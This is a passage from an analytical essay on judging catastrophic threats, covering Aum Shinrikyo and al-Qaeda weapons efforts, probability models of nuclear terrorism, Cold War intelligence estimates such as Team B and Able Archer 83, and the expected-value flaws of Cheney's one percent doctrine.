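Twenty deaths is a small toll for a rich organisation that had been attempting mass murder for five years. Bleek thinks the biological programme had so many faults that fixing any one would not have saved it. Its chief scientist was trained to work with viruses rather than bacteria, and he lacked the practical skill that comes from long laboratory experience. The cult's structure made things worse, because about a dozen leaders did much of the secret work themselves, even driving the trucks, and exaggerated their progress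 to please Asahara.

Danzig does not find Aum Shinrikyo's failures very reassuring, because the cult kept returning to chemical and biological weapons after each one, and the police gave it time to do so. Officers collected samples in 1993 after neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Police action could disrupt the cult's work, however. When three leaders were arrested over a land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. The study, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2011), compares the threat from such groups to Russian roulette, because most turn out to be harmless but a few are dangerous.

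Researchers disagree about what Aum wanted. Torres cites it as a movement that believed the world had to be destroyed to be saved. FJehn describes the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer's interviews with members after the attack. Juergensmeyer concluded that they hoped to survive a nuclear war started by others, rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. If so, Asahara would not have pressed Torres's button, although he might have welcomed a war that killed billions.

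### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda's interest in nuclear weapons began by 1994. Jamal al-Fadl, a defector, told a New York court in 2001 that he had helped the group try to buy uranium in Sudan for $1.5 million, though he did not know whether the sale went through. Osama bin Laden said in 1998 that acquiring such weapons for the defence of Muslims was a religious duty. In August 2001 he and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan, neither of whom was a weapons designer. There is no good evidence that al-Qaeda ever had the material for a bomb, though bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist in November 2001 that he had nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

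The biological work went further and had two separate branches, one under a Pakistani microbiologist and the other under Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian who had studied biology in California. The American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 interrupted both, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the programme, which is not known to have killed anyone, had been more advanced than American intelligence agencies believed before the invasion.

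In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. According to Bleek, Asahara decided after his own failures that the Americans had exaggerated such warnings to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

By 2006 Jenkins had revised his view, writing that many terrorists now wanted a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead. But he still saw terrorism as theatre. In a 2008 book, also called *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?*, he distinguished nuclear terrorism from nuclear terror, meaning the fear of it, and suggested that al-Qaeda had become the first terrorist nuclear power without owning a nuclear weapon.

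The revision concerns thousands of deaths, perhaps millions. In 2003 Nasir al-Fahd, a Saudi cleric sympathetic to al-Qaeda, issued a ruling that would have permitted killing up to ten million Americans in retaliation for Muslim deaths. That is less than a hundredth of Bostrom's threshold, and retaliation gives no reason to kill everyone. Religious language can mislead assessors. Meggitt, whose 2020 article FJehn reviews, warns that analysts apply the label "apocalyptic terrorism" too freely, since groups such as the Islamic State use talk of the end times to recruit and drop it when it stops being useful.

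### Do intent and competence exclude each other?

Aum's bungling suggests the comforting theory that the people who want mass destruction are the least able to achieve it. Someone who hates everyone will struggle to recruit collaborators. Skilled scientists usually have careers and families to lose, and a group in hiding cannot easily consult experts, test its work or admit its mistakes.

If trained scientists are less likely than other people to want to cause destruction, multiplying the number of able people by the share of destructive people in the population overestimates how many people are both. If one person in a million is destructive, the 180,000 geneticists on Sotos's list would include an average of 0.18 destructive people. If destructive people were ten times rarer among trained scientists than among everyone else, the average would be 0.018. But some people acquire the skill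 because they already want to cause destruction, and if that made destructive people ten times more common among scientists, the average would be 1.8.

The record of attacks is at least consistent with the theory that people with the skill to kill millions rarely want to. Derrick Tin and colleagues (2022) found 33 attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019 in a large terrorism database. The attacks killed nine people and injured 806. Most of the injured were victims of the Rajneeshees, a sect in Oregon that contaminated restaurant salad bars in 1984 to keep voters at home during a county election, making 751 people ill. Five of the nine deaths came from the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who killed himself before any trial, and some scientists still doubt the case against him. If the FBI was right, Ivins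 had more skill than anyone in the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo but no evident wish to kill millions.

With only two or three serious programmes in the record, this pattern could easily be luck. A database of attacks also leaves out undiscovered plots and attempts that ended before an attack.

Organisations further weaken the theory that intent and competence rarely occur in the same person, because one member can supply the intent and another the competence. Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, could not have made sarin himself. He recruited graduates who could, drawing them in through religion long before he asked them to kill. Many of the ordinary members who staffed the weapons plants probably did not know what they were making. An assessor looking for one person with both the intent and the competence would have missed Aum.

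A group with modest skills might also do enormous harm if it acted at a critical moment. Kallenborn and Ackerman found no group with both the will and the means to kill everyone directly, but they note that some groups could have sabotaged an effort to prevent a disaster from another cause. For example, if an asteroid were heading for Earth, terrorists might be able to wreck the mission to deflect it.

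Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, thinks a small set of powerful institutions would bear most responsibility if a global catastrophe happened, including the armed forces of nuclear states, fossil-fuel companies and large technology firms. These "Agents of Doom" are capable of causing a catastrophe but do not want one. Torres, who began by studying people who do want one, now thinks researchers should combine the two approaches.

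### One in three or one in a million?

The most closely studied case is a terrorist group with a nuclear bomb. In 2006 Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, published a mathematical model for estimating the probability of a nuclear terrorist attack. He multiplied the number of groups that might try by how often each would attempt to get nuclear material. He then multiplied the result by the chances that an attempt would succeed, that the group could turn the material into a bomb and that it could deliver the bomb. He allowed for several ways of getting the material, including theft, the black market and help from a state. With inputs he considered plausible, the chance of such an attack within ten years was 29 per cent, or about 3.4 per cent a year.

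John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks the danger of nuclear terrorism is negligible. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he listed twenty hurdles that a terrorist group would have to clear, such as finding corrupt insiders without walking into a police trap and keeping everyone involved quiet for months. If the group had an even chance at each hurdle, which Mueller considered generous, its chance of clearing all twenty would be about one in a million.

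His result depends very heavily on the chance he gives to each step.

| Chance of clearing each hurdle | Chance of clearing all twenty |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 1 million |
| 70% | about 1 in 1,250 |
| 80% | about 1 in 87 |
| 90% | about 1 in 8 |

The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides the task. If a group has a 50 per cent chance of completing one stage, and the analyst splits that stage into two equally difficult steps, each step should have a chance of about 71 per cent. Assigning 50 per cent to each step instead would halve the estimate with no new evidence. Bunn's broad stages can make the estimate too high, because an analyst who assigns a single probability to "build a bomb" may overlook many of the ways to fail.

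Multiplying the chances also assumes that the hurdles are independent, but a group disciplined enough to clear the first ten is probably better than average at the other ten. Suppose that one group in a hundred is excellent, with a 95 per cent chance at every hurdle, and that the rest have slightly less than a 50 per cent chance at each. The average chance at the first hurdle is still 50 per cent. But a group picked at random has about a one in 280 chance of clearing all twenty, more than 3,000 times Mueller's figure, and nearly all of that chance comes from the excellent groups.

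Repeated attempts matter much less by themselves. At Mueller's odds, a hundred independent attempts by different groups would have only about a one in 10,000 chance of producing a bomb. At odds of one in 280, they would have a 30 per cent chance, which happens to be almost the same as Bunn's estimate. A hundred serious attempts is many more than anyone has observed.

Attackers can also choose their route. A group that needs only one of four possible suppliers, and has an even chance with each, will find one 94 per cent of the time if it can approach them all without getting caught. Mueller would answer that each approach risks meeting an undercover officer. Which point matters more depends on how good the police are. Attackers can choose their weapon as well as their supplier. Someone who multiplied the odds of each step in Aum's biological weapons programme in 1992 would have been right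 to expect failure, but would not have foreseen the cult's switch to sarin.

Twenty years without a nuclear terrorist attack are weak evidence for Mueller's estimate. If the risk had been 3.4 per cent a year, the chance of no attack in that time would have been about one half, so someone who started with even odds between the two estimates should now favour Mueller's by about two to one. The danger may also have been real in 2006 and have fallen since, because many countries have improved the security of their nuclear material.

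Even Bunn's figure is for a much smaller event than Bostrom's catastrophe. One crude bomb might kill a hundred thousand people or more in a city, far below Bostrom's threshold unless it started a war between states. A newer estimate for biology also uses a much lower threshold. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, reported that its median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year, before allowing for further advances in AI. Bostrom's threshold is about 12,000 times as many deaths.

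## How well did Cold War intelligence judge nuclear capability and intent?

The Soviet Union was much easier to assess than a hidden terrorist group. American agencies studied one government for more than forty years, with spies, radar stations, spy planes and satellites. Historians can check much of their work. According to CIA's *Intentions and Capabilities*, the agency had released several hundred of its forecasts about the Soviet Union by 1993, and it released another 80 on Soviet nuclear forces in November 1994.

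The most important of these forecasts were the National Intelligence Estimates. The CIA usually drafted them, and the other agencies, including the intelligence branches of the army, navy and air force, agreed or dissented in footnotes. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* (2003), a study for the CIA, former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff compares the forecasts with what the Soviet Union turned out to have. He concludes that the agencies generally overstated the threat, but that some of their forecasts were much too low and that they counted existing forces fairly accurately from the early 1960s.

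### Why analysts leaned towards the worst case

An analyst could report either what he thought most likely or the most dangerous thing he thought plausible. Garthoff says nobody put this choice to policymakers directly, so analysts often made it themselves and leaned towards the worst plausible case. They believed that underestimating the Soviet Union could bring defeat, while overestimating it would only mean buying more defence than the country needed.

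This reasoning is sound for some decisions. Suppose that failing to prepare for one Soviet missile does the United States nine times as much harm as preparing for one that doesn't exist. To minimize the average harm, it should prepare for a number that the true figure has only a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. If the analysts' best guess is 100 missiles, that number might be 300. But 300 is a figure for planning, and the analysts still think 100 is more likely. A general who mistakes 300 for their best guess and triples it to add his own safety margin will prepare for 900.

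Judgements about intent came under similar pressure. In April 1950 the CIA expected Moscow to have 200 atomic bombs by the middle of 1954, but judged that even this many would not necessarily lead it to attack. The State Department's intelligence bureau and all the military intelligence offices dissented. Officials drafting NSC 68, the policy paper behind American rearmament, used the CIA's number but ignored its judgement about intent. The CIA gave in to the pressure and abandoned that judgement in June, before the start of the Korean War, which might otherwise have explained the change.

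After the Korean War began in June 1950, the estimates became more alarming. In August the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs, when it had no stockpile of ready weapons. In December the US intelligence agencies warned that Moscow might already have decided on general war. In their worst-case studies, they usually assumed a Soviet attack eighteen months to two years ahead, and they kept moving the date later. They did not agree until January 1952 that the Kremlin was unlikely to start a world war deliberately that year.

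### Bombers and missiles

Between 1955 and 1957, US intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would build 700 to 800 heavy bombers able to reach the United States. It never had more than 150, plus about 50 used as refuelling tankers. The projections came from the air force, whose analysts knew little about Soviet factories and relied on assumptions about what the Soviet military would need. Reports of a "bomber gap" alarmed the public. The CIA then studied U-2 spy plane photographs of the factories and by 1958 had shown that the gap did not exist.

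By that time there were fears of a "missile gap". In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. That December the agencies forecast that it would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1961, but it had only four by then.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The evidence was also ambiguous. When Soviet engineers stopped testing the missile for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the CIA, the army and the navy suspected they had run into trouble, while the air force thought they had solved its problems and were already deploying it. Moscow had in fact decided to wait for a better missile, and satellite photographs settled the argument in 1961.

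The agencies also made large errors in the other direction, as Garthoff's figures show.

| What the agencies forecast | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers (forecasts of 1955–57) | 700–800 | at most 150, plus some 50 tankers |
| Intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 (forecast of 1957) | up to 500 | 4 |
| Medium bombers by 1958 (forecasts of 1954–57) | about 700 | more than 1,400 by 1960 |
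| Launchers for medium-range and intermediate-range missiles (forecasts of 1960) | 250 | 709 by 1964 |
| Intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970 (forecast of 1964) | 400–700 | 1,371 |

American analysts worried most about weapons that could reach America, and they expected Soviet planners to have the same priorities. They therefore forecast too many long-range weapons in the 1950s and too few that could reach only Europe or Asia. In 1963 they admitted they struggled to understand why Moscow wanted so many weapons to use against areas they called "peripheral". These areas included bases on the Soviet Union's borders from which American aircraft could attack it.

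The low forecasts of Soviet intercontinental missiles in the 1960s had a different cause: analysts assumed that Moscow wanted a satisfactory deterrent and that several hundred missiles would provide one. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, because the United States also wanted a deterrent and had already decided to build more than 1,000 missiles. Even the air force, which had exaggerated badly a few years earlier, forecast only 600 to 900 Soviet missiles for 1970.

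In two articles in 1974, the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed that American officials had forecast too few Soviet missiles year after year in the 1960s. He thought this record contradicted the belief, common at the time, that exaggerated American fears were driving an arms race.

Abbot Smith of the CIA thought judging capability was close to a science. That was reasonable for counting the missiles a state already had, at least once satellites could photograph them. But to forecast how many it would have in five years, analysts had to guess what its leaders wanted. They erred in opposite directions in the late 1950s and the 1960s partly because they made opposite guesses about Soviet aims.

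By 1960 the estimates of whether Moscow wanted war had improved. That February the agencies wrote that Soviet leaders meant their forces mainly to deter an attack and did not expect ever to be able to start a general war safely. The air force dissented, and in December it warned that over the next 24 months the Soviet Union might feel strong enough to make the United States choose between war and backing down. The Cuban missile crisis came within two years, but Garthoff attributes it to Soviet weakness in long-range weapons, and Moscow backed down. The agencies had also misjudged Soviet plans for Cuba, unanimously concluding that Khrushchev would probably not put missiles there.

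### Team B

As the Soviet missile force grew far beyond the forecasts, some officials began to think that the CIA was too complacent. The most influential were on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders. A Senate committee's report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, traces the Team B exercise to the board's belief that the estimates had underrated Soviet progress. The board wanted outside experts to write a rival estimate using the same secret evidence as the official analysts. William Colby, the director of the CIA, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

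There were three such teams, but "Team B" usually means the one on Soviet objectives, which first met on 18 August 1976. According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), its leader was Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, and those present included Paul Wolfowitz, later deputy defence secretary, and General Daniel Graham. Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC 68, and Nitze did join. The board had asked for people who were more sceptical of Soviet aims than the CIA was, so the team was unlikely to conclude that the CIA was too pessimistic.

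Team B argued that the official analysts had counted Soviet weapons carefully but wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about them as Americans did. It set out to infer those leaders' aims from their military doctrine and the weapons they were building. It argued that the build-up went well beyond what deterrence required. Soviet military writers discussed how to fight and win a nuclear war, and Team B saw no sign that Soviet leaders accepted the American idea that both sides were safer if neither could win. It concluded that Moscow was seeking enough superiority to force the West to give way, or to win a war if the West refused, and might expect to have it within ten years.

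Both parts of the argument have weaknesses. The United States had built even larger forces in the name of deterrence, as Garthoff points out, so a large arsenal was not by itself evidence of an aggressive aim. Doctrine was also ambiguous, since an army can plan to win a nuclear war without wanting to start one. Richard Betts, commenting on Garthoff's study, distinguished a state's motives for having weapons from its plans for using them if war came. A plan to attack at once if war breaks out is evidence of conditional intent, but Team B treated it as evidence of a drive for domination.

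Team B also found it ominous that American intelligence had no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound. Such a system could have existed undetected, but if finding it and failing to find it both count as bad news, no search can be reassuring. The same problem arose in 2003 over Iraq's weapons.

Team B's forecasts turned out badly. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. It also expected a mobile missile defence, which never appeared. Team B denied that economic problems would restrain Soviet military spending, but Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of that spending, and growth stayed slow for nine years. Garthoff thinks virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong.

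Growth in Soviet military spending began to slow before Team B had reported, so the slowdown cannot be explained by the United States heeding Team B's warning and rearming. A defender of Team B could still argue that this rearmament averted the danger, and it might explain why Moscow never felt strong enough to challenge the West.

Other defences of Team B concern its method more than its forecasts. Steven Rosen, a Harvard political scientist who also commented on Garthoff's study, thinks it was useful to make analysts confront a view they disliked. He believes the exercise taught them that Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons differently and thought superiority worth a great deal of money. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints extracts from Team B's report and argues that analysts still make the mistakes Team B identified. In one extract, Team B complains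 that the official estimates concentrated on the threat of massive nuclear war and ignored how Moscow could use its arsenal for political pressure without firing anything.

An internal CIA review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but agreed with the critics that the agencies put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. Betts regretted that the exercise ended before the two sides had fully debated their differences. Someone leaked Team B's conclusions to the press, and Garthoff thinks they had little direct effect on later estimates.

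Every year from 1974 to 1986, US intelligence agencies overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. In 1982 CIA analysts noticed one reason. Each forecast programme looked plausible by itself, but Moscow could not have afforded them all. If five new weapons each have a 60 per cent chance of going ahead, a forecast that a particular one will go ahead is more likely right than wrong, but a forecast that all five will has only about an 8 per cent chance of being right. The CIA had developed a better method by 1986, but the annual estimates remained too high.

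### What leaders and agencies look at

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), an article by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines which evidence people use to judge an adversary's intentions. It covers the Carter administration, Reagan's second term and Britain's view of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. Yarhi-Milo went through more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports to see what officials cited as evidence and what had happened when they changed their minds.

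Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how observers judge another state's intent. The first is that they rely on its military capabilities. The second is that they rely on its costly actions, such as withdrawing from a war, because a hostile state would be unlikely to take them just to deceive. Her own explanation is that attention is selective. Leaders notice vivid evidence, especially their own meetings with foreign leaders, and interpret it through what they already believe. Intelligence agencies rely on what they know best, which is usually weapons. The evidence strongly supported her explanation and gave mixed support to the other two.

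Under Carter, American intelligence agencies disagreed about Soviet aims, but they all based their views on military strength. The stronger an agency thought the Soviet Union was, the more aggressive it expected Moscow to be. Carter's advisers hardly mentioned the Soviet military build-up. In February 1978 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table that classified Soviet behaviour as benign, neutral or malignant but did not include Soviet forces. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter decided that Moscow was expansionist. He was angry partly because he thought he had reached an understanding with Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, at their summit that June. Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state, considered the invasion an aberration with a mainly defensive motive.

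Ronald Reagan, by contrast, came to believe that Soviet intentions had improved. The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and Mikhail Gorbachev's domestic reforms impressed him, as did Gorbachev himself, whom he met at four summits and came to regard as a friend. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until 1987, saw no sign of better intentions in any of this. The intelligence agencies were still looking mainly at weapons. On 1 December 1988 they wrote that they had no convincing evidence of a basic change in how the Soviet Union would fight a nuclear war. Within a week Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men without asking for anything in return.

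Yarhi-Milo does not try to judge whether the observers were right, and neither kind of evidence looks reliable in her cases. Reagan's trust in Gorbachev worked out well, but Neville Chamberlain also met and trusted Hitler, and that trust was misplaced.

Her findings about the agencies create a problem for Singer's equation, which multiplies capability by intent. An analyst who infers intent from the number of missiles counts the missiles twice. Suppose a state deserves 4 out of 10 for capability, but an agency gives it 8. If the agency also raises its score for intent from 4 to 8 to match, the threat score quadruples from 16 to 64.

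### How Moscow judged Washington

Soviet intelligence seems to have had similar faults. Garthoff says that, like American intelligence, it always assumed the other side would start a war, and that the available evidence suggests it greatly exaggerated how aggressive the West was.

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for a surprise nuclear attack and ordered them to look for signs of one. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers in London and other Western capitals had to report signs such as how many windows were lit at night in government buildings and whether hospitals were collecting more blood. These signs were useful only if officers knew what was normal, since ministry staff also work late for routine reasons, such as preparing budgets.

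Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that many of his colleagues did not believe in the danger. They sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them, and those reports then added to Moscow's worry. The KGB also used a computer model to compare the two countries' strength. By 1984, according to an American review released in 2015, the model rated Soviet strength at 45 per cent of American strength. American military intelligence chiefs had been arguing since 1980 that the balance was moving in Moscow's favour.

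In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised ordering the use of nuclear weapons. The timing was bad because the shooting down of the Korean airliner and Petrov's false alarm had both happened in September, and new American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes were about to arrive in West Germany. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert level.

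The extent of Moscow's alarm is still disputed. In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war and that much of the talk of war was propaganda. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had asked for Team B, judged this conclusion much too confident. It thought the United States might unknowingly have put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger.

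The historian Simon Miles took the opposite view in a 2020 article, *The War Scare That Wasn't*. He argued that RYAN was still being set up in 1983 and that Soviet leaders, who had spies inside NATO, knew Able Archer was an exercise. Researchers have found no record of the Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, discussing the exercise at the time, and some senior Soviet officers later said they did not remember it.

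There is reasonably good evidence that the aircraft were put on alert, but not that Soviet leaders believed an attack was coming. Commanders may have taken precautions during an exercise that looked unusually realistic while the leaders in Moscow stayed fairly calm. That would still have been dangerous, because an American alert in response would have given the Soviet commanders a better reason to worry. Reagan wrote in his diary that month that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that someone should tell them nobody intended to do it.

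### How assessments help to shape the threat

Garthoff's main criticism is that American analysts treated the Soviet threat as something they could measure but not affect. They almost never considered that Soviet intentions and forces were partly a response to American ones. American forces, in turn, depended partly on the analysts' reports. Garthoff thinks they overlooked this because they saw Soviet aims as mainly offensive, and a state bent on conquest would presumably arm itself whatever its victims did.

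Exaggerating a threat can create part of it. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles and want only to match each other. If both count accurately, neither builds any more. If each in turn overestimates the other's force by 20 per cent and builds up to that estimate, the first goes to 120, the second to 144, and then the first to 173. After ten such steps, one of them has 619 missiles.

Between 1963 and 1967 the United States added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers to its arsenal. Over the next five years the Soviet Union added 1,050, a build-up that Team B and others called unprecedented. By then the United States had stopped adding missiles and was fitting several warheads to each one instead, so in 1980 it still led by 9,200 warheads to 6,000.

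This sequence does not prove that one build-up caused the other. After backing down over Cuba, Moscow might have wanted a thousand missiles whatever the Americans did. Wohlstetter's evidence also counts against a simple spiral, because the Soviet force grew fastest when American forecasts of it were too low. Garthoff himself says the United States did not generally design its forces to match Soviet ones, and he finds it hard to judge how much the estimates affected policy.

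Even a modest effect would weaken the argument for worst-case estimates, which assumes that overestimating an enemy costs only money. If the extra weapons lead the enemy to build more, or make it more likely to believe that an attack is coming, they increase the risk they were meant to guard against. The nine-to-one ratio that justified planning for 300 missiles would then be too high.

To allow for this, analysts would have had to study American forces alongside Soviet ones, which the military did not want. In 1979 and 1980 Stansfield Turner, then director of the CIA, added calculations of what Soviet forces could achieve against American ones to the intelligence estimates. These calculations, of what Smith would have called net capability, made the Soviet Union look less formidable. The heads of the military intelligence services objected that only the Pentagon should assess American forces,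 and the 1980 estimate contained two rival sets of conclusions. In the early 1980s the CIA agreed to leave such comparisons out of the estimates and to work more closely with the Pentagon office that made them.

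## Should a small chance of catastrophe be treated as a certainty?

Satellite photographs could correct a worst-case estimate of Soviet missiles. After the attacks of September 2001, US Vice President Dick Cheney suggested that some threats were too grave for the government to wait until it knew how likely they were.

That November George Tenet, the director of the CIA, briefed Cheney on the meeting in Afghanistan between al-Qaeda's leaders and Pakistani nuclear scientists. Cheney replied that if there was a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to develop a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of ...". The journalist Ron Suskind reports the remark in *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, an extract from his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*.

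Cheney was talking about one suspicion, which Suskind generalized into a rule. In the PBS NewsHour interview *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind read the passage aloud and then summarized it in his own words, saying that the government should act on a 1 per cent chance of "the unimaginable" as if it were certain. He believes this standard guided the administration for years.

Cheney had not said what the response should be. Tenet flew to Pakistan to press its president for help, and the Pakistani authorities detained and questioned the scientists. These steps were modest enough that a chance far below 1 per cent would have justified them.

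The doctrine is much more demanding when applied as a general rule. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher who discussed it in the London Review of Books in 2008, points out that it makes most intelligence work unnecessary, because officials no longer need to find out whether a suspicion is true. He also thinks it would justify torture. Many people who oppose torture make an exception for a prisoner who knows where a nuclear bomb is about to explode. Under the doctrine, a 1 per cent chance that he knows would be enough. If interrogators tortured a hundred prisoners who each had that chance of knowing, about 99 would not know where a bomb was.

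### What a 1 per cent chance justifies

Cheney was right that a government should sometimes act against an unlikely disaster. A 1 per cent chance of a million deaths amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. If a precaution would remove that danger but kill 500 people, the government should take it. If the only way to remove the danger is a war that would kill 50,000 people, the war would cause five times as many deaths as it prevented, on average.

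Treating the 1 per cent chance as a certainty raises the expected loss from 10,000 deaths to a million. The doctrine would therefore justify the war, and any other response that killed fewer than a million people, when the limit should be 10,000.

Following the doctrine can also mean doing too little. The mathematician John Allen Paulos (2006), in *Who's Counting*, notes that doctors routinely vaccinate people against diseases they have much less than a 1 per cent chance of catching. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of a million deaths, yet it falls below Cheney's threshold. American regulators sometimes make this mistake. According to Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, the Supreme Court has in some circumstances let them round a small, uncertain risk of disaster down to zero.

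The errors add up when a government has many suspicions. If ten independent suspicions each have a 1 per cent chance of being true, there is a 90 per cent chance that all ten are false, but a government following the doctrine acts on every one. If each response kills 50,000 people, the ten responses kill 500,000 to prevent an expected 100,000 deaths. With a hundred suspicions, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is true, but acting on them all would kill five million people to prevent an expected one million deaths.

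Paulos thinks people could mistakenly put a huge number of threats above 1 per cent. Waldron gives the example of American officials who suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding the map coordinates of its targets in digital photographs. The government sent soldiers to Grand Central Station in New York several times in 2003 because of this suspicion, which turned out to have almost no basis. Soldiers guarding a station because of a false lead cannot follow up a better one. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* argues that American defence spending in general has the same problem, because preparing for the worst case takes money from protection against more likely dangers.

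The doctrine becomes more dangerous if an enemy adopts it too. Paulos imagines a man in a bar who gets a hard stare from a stranger, decides there is at least a 1 per cent chance that the stranger will shoot him, and shoots first. The situation resembles Schelling's example of the burglar. In the earlier example of two countries that feared a surprise attack, each leader had reason to strike first only if the chance of an enemy attack was above 10 per cent. The doctrine lowers that threshold to 1 per cent for both sides, and each side knows how little it would take to make the other attack.

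### Probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) gives a psychological explanation for why such a rule might appeal to people. When an outcome arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it is and think too little about how likely it is.

His clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 for a 1 per cent chance and $18 for a 99 per cent chance, close to what a careful gambler would pay. They asked others about a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1 per cent chance and only $10 for a 99 per cent chance.

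Sunstein ran a similar test with 83 law students, who said how much they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer from drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, a tenfold increase in the risk raised the average payment from about $71 to $194. When he described it in gruesome terms, the same increase raised the average from about $133 to $241. He had expected the smaller proportional rise, but with so few students the difference could have been due to chance.

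People can also neglect probability by treating a small risk as zero. In another study that Sunstein cites, researchers told people that their chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, and 90 per cent said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 50,000 trips, that chance adds up to about one in 80.

These findings come from students and members of the public answering hypothetical questions, whereas a vice-president has a large staff to check his first reaction. Sunstein expects people to pay more attention to probability when they can see what a precaution would cost. But the findings may help explain why officials apply the doctrine so selectively. Bertram (2008), in *The one per cent doctrine*, complains that the American government reserved it for military and terrorist threats and did not apply it to climate change. According to a City Journal review of his book *Worst-Case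 Scenarios*, Sunstein thinks the attacks of 2001 gave Americans a vivid picture of terrorism, while climate change had produced nothing comparable.

### When waiting is worth the risk

A government that suspects a threat can often look for more evidence before it decides. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a hostile state is preparing an attack that would kill a million people, and that a war killing 50,000 would certainly prevent it. Inspectors could investigate for six months. If the preparations are real, the inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of finding them, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the attack comes before they finish. The inspectors never report preparations that do not exist.

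| Policy | Expected deaths if the chance is 1% | Expected deaths if the chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Go to war now | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Do nothing | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Inspect, and go to war only if the inspectors find something | about 1,900 | about 56,000 |

At 1 per cent, inspection is by far the best policy, because it nearly always avoids both the war and the attack. At 30 per cent, going to war at once is slightly better, because the inspectors might miss the preparations or run out of time. Waiting is most valuable when the suspicion is weak, the inspectors are good and the threat develops slowly. The doctrine treats a weak suspicion as a strong one, so it rules out waiting when waiting would help most.

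People often argue that an irreversible disaster is a special case. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposes a limited rule for such dangers. Regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay for an "option", meaning something that lets them prevent the harm later if it proves serious. Inspections are one such option. He adds that when a catastrophe is possible, special precautions against the worst outcome make sense. According to City Journal, he means this mainly for cases where nobody can work out the probability, and he warns that the precaution could make things worse.

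Irreversibility makes the possible loss larger, sometimes enormously. If humanity became extinct, the loss would include everyone who might have lived later. But a larger loss still has to be multiplied by its probability. Deaths in a war are irreversible too, so an irreversible loss on one side of the comparison is not enough to decide it.

### The case for acting early

The Bush administration's better argument was that waiting had become more dangerous. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) explains that the United States had relied on deterrence during the Cold War, when its enemy had cities to lose. A suicide attacker is not afraid to die, and his organisation may have no territory to threaten. If such a group got a nuclear bomb or a pathogen from a hostile state, it might attack without warning.

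The administration's National Security Strategy of September 2002 held that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting before the time and place of an attack were known. The strategy called such action pre-emptive, though attacking before a threat is imminent is usually called preventive war. A larger possible loss justifies action at a lower probability, and a danger that could appear without warning makes waiting less valuable, so the strategy's argument does not require treating a small chance as a certainty.

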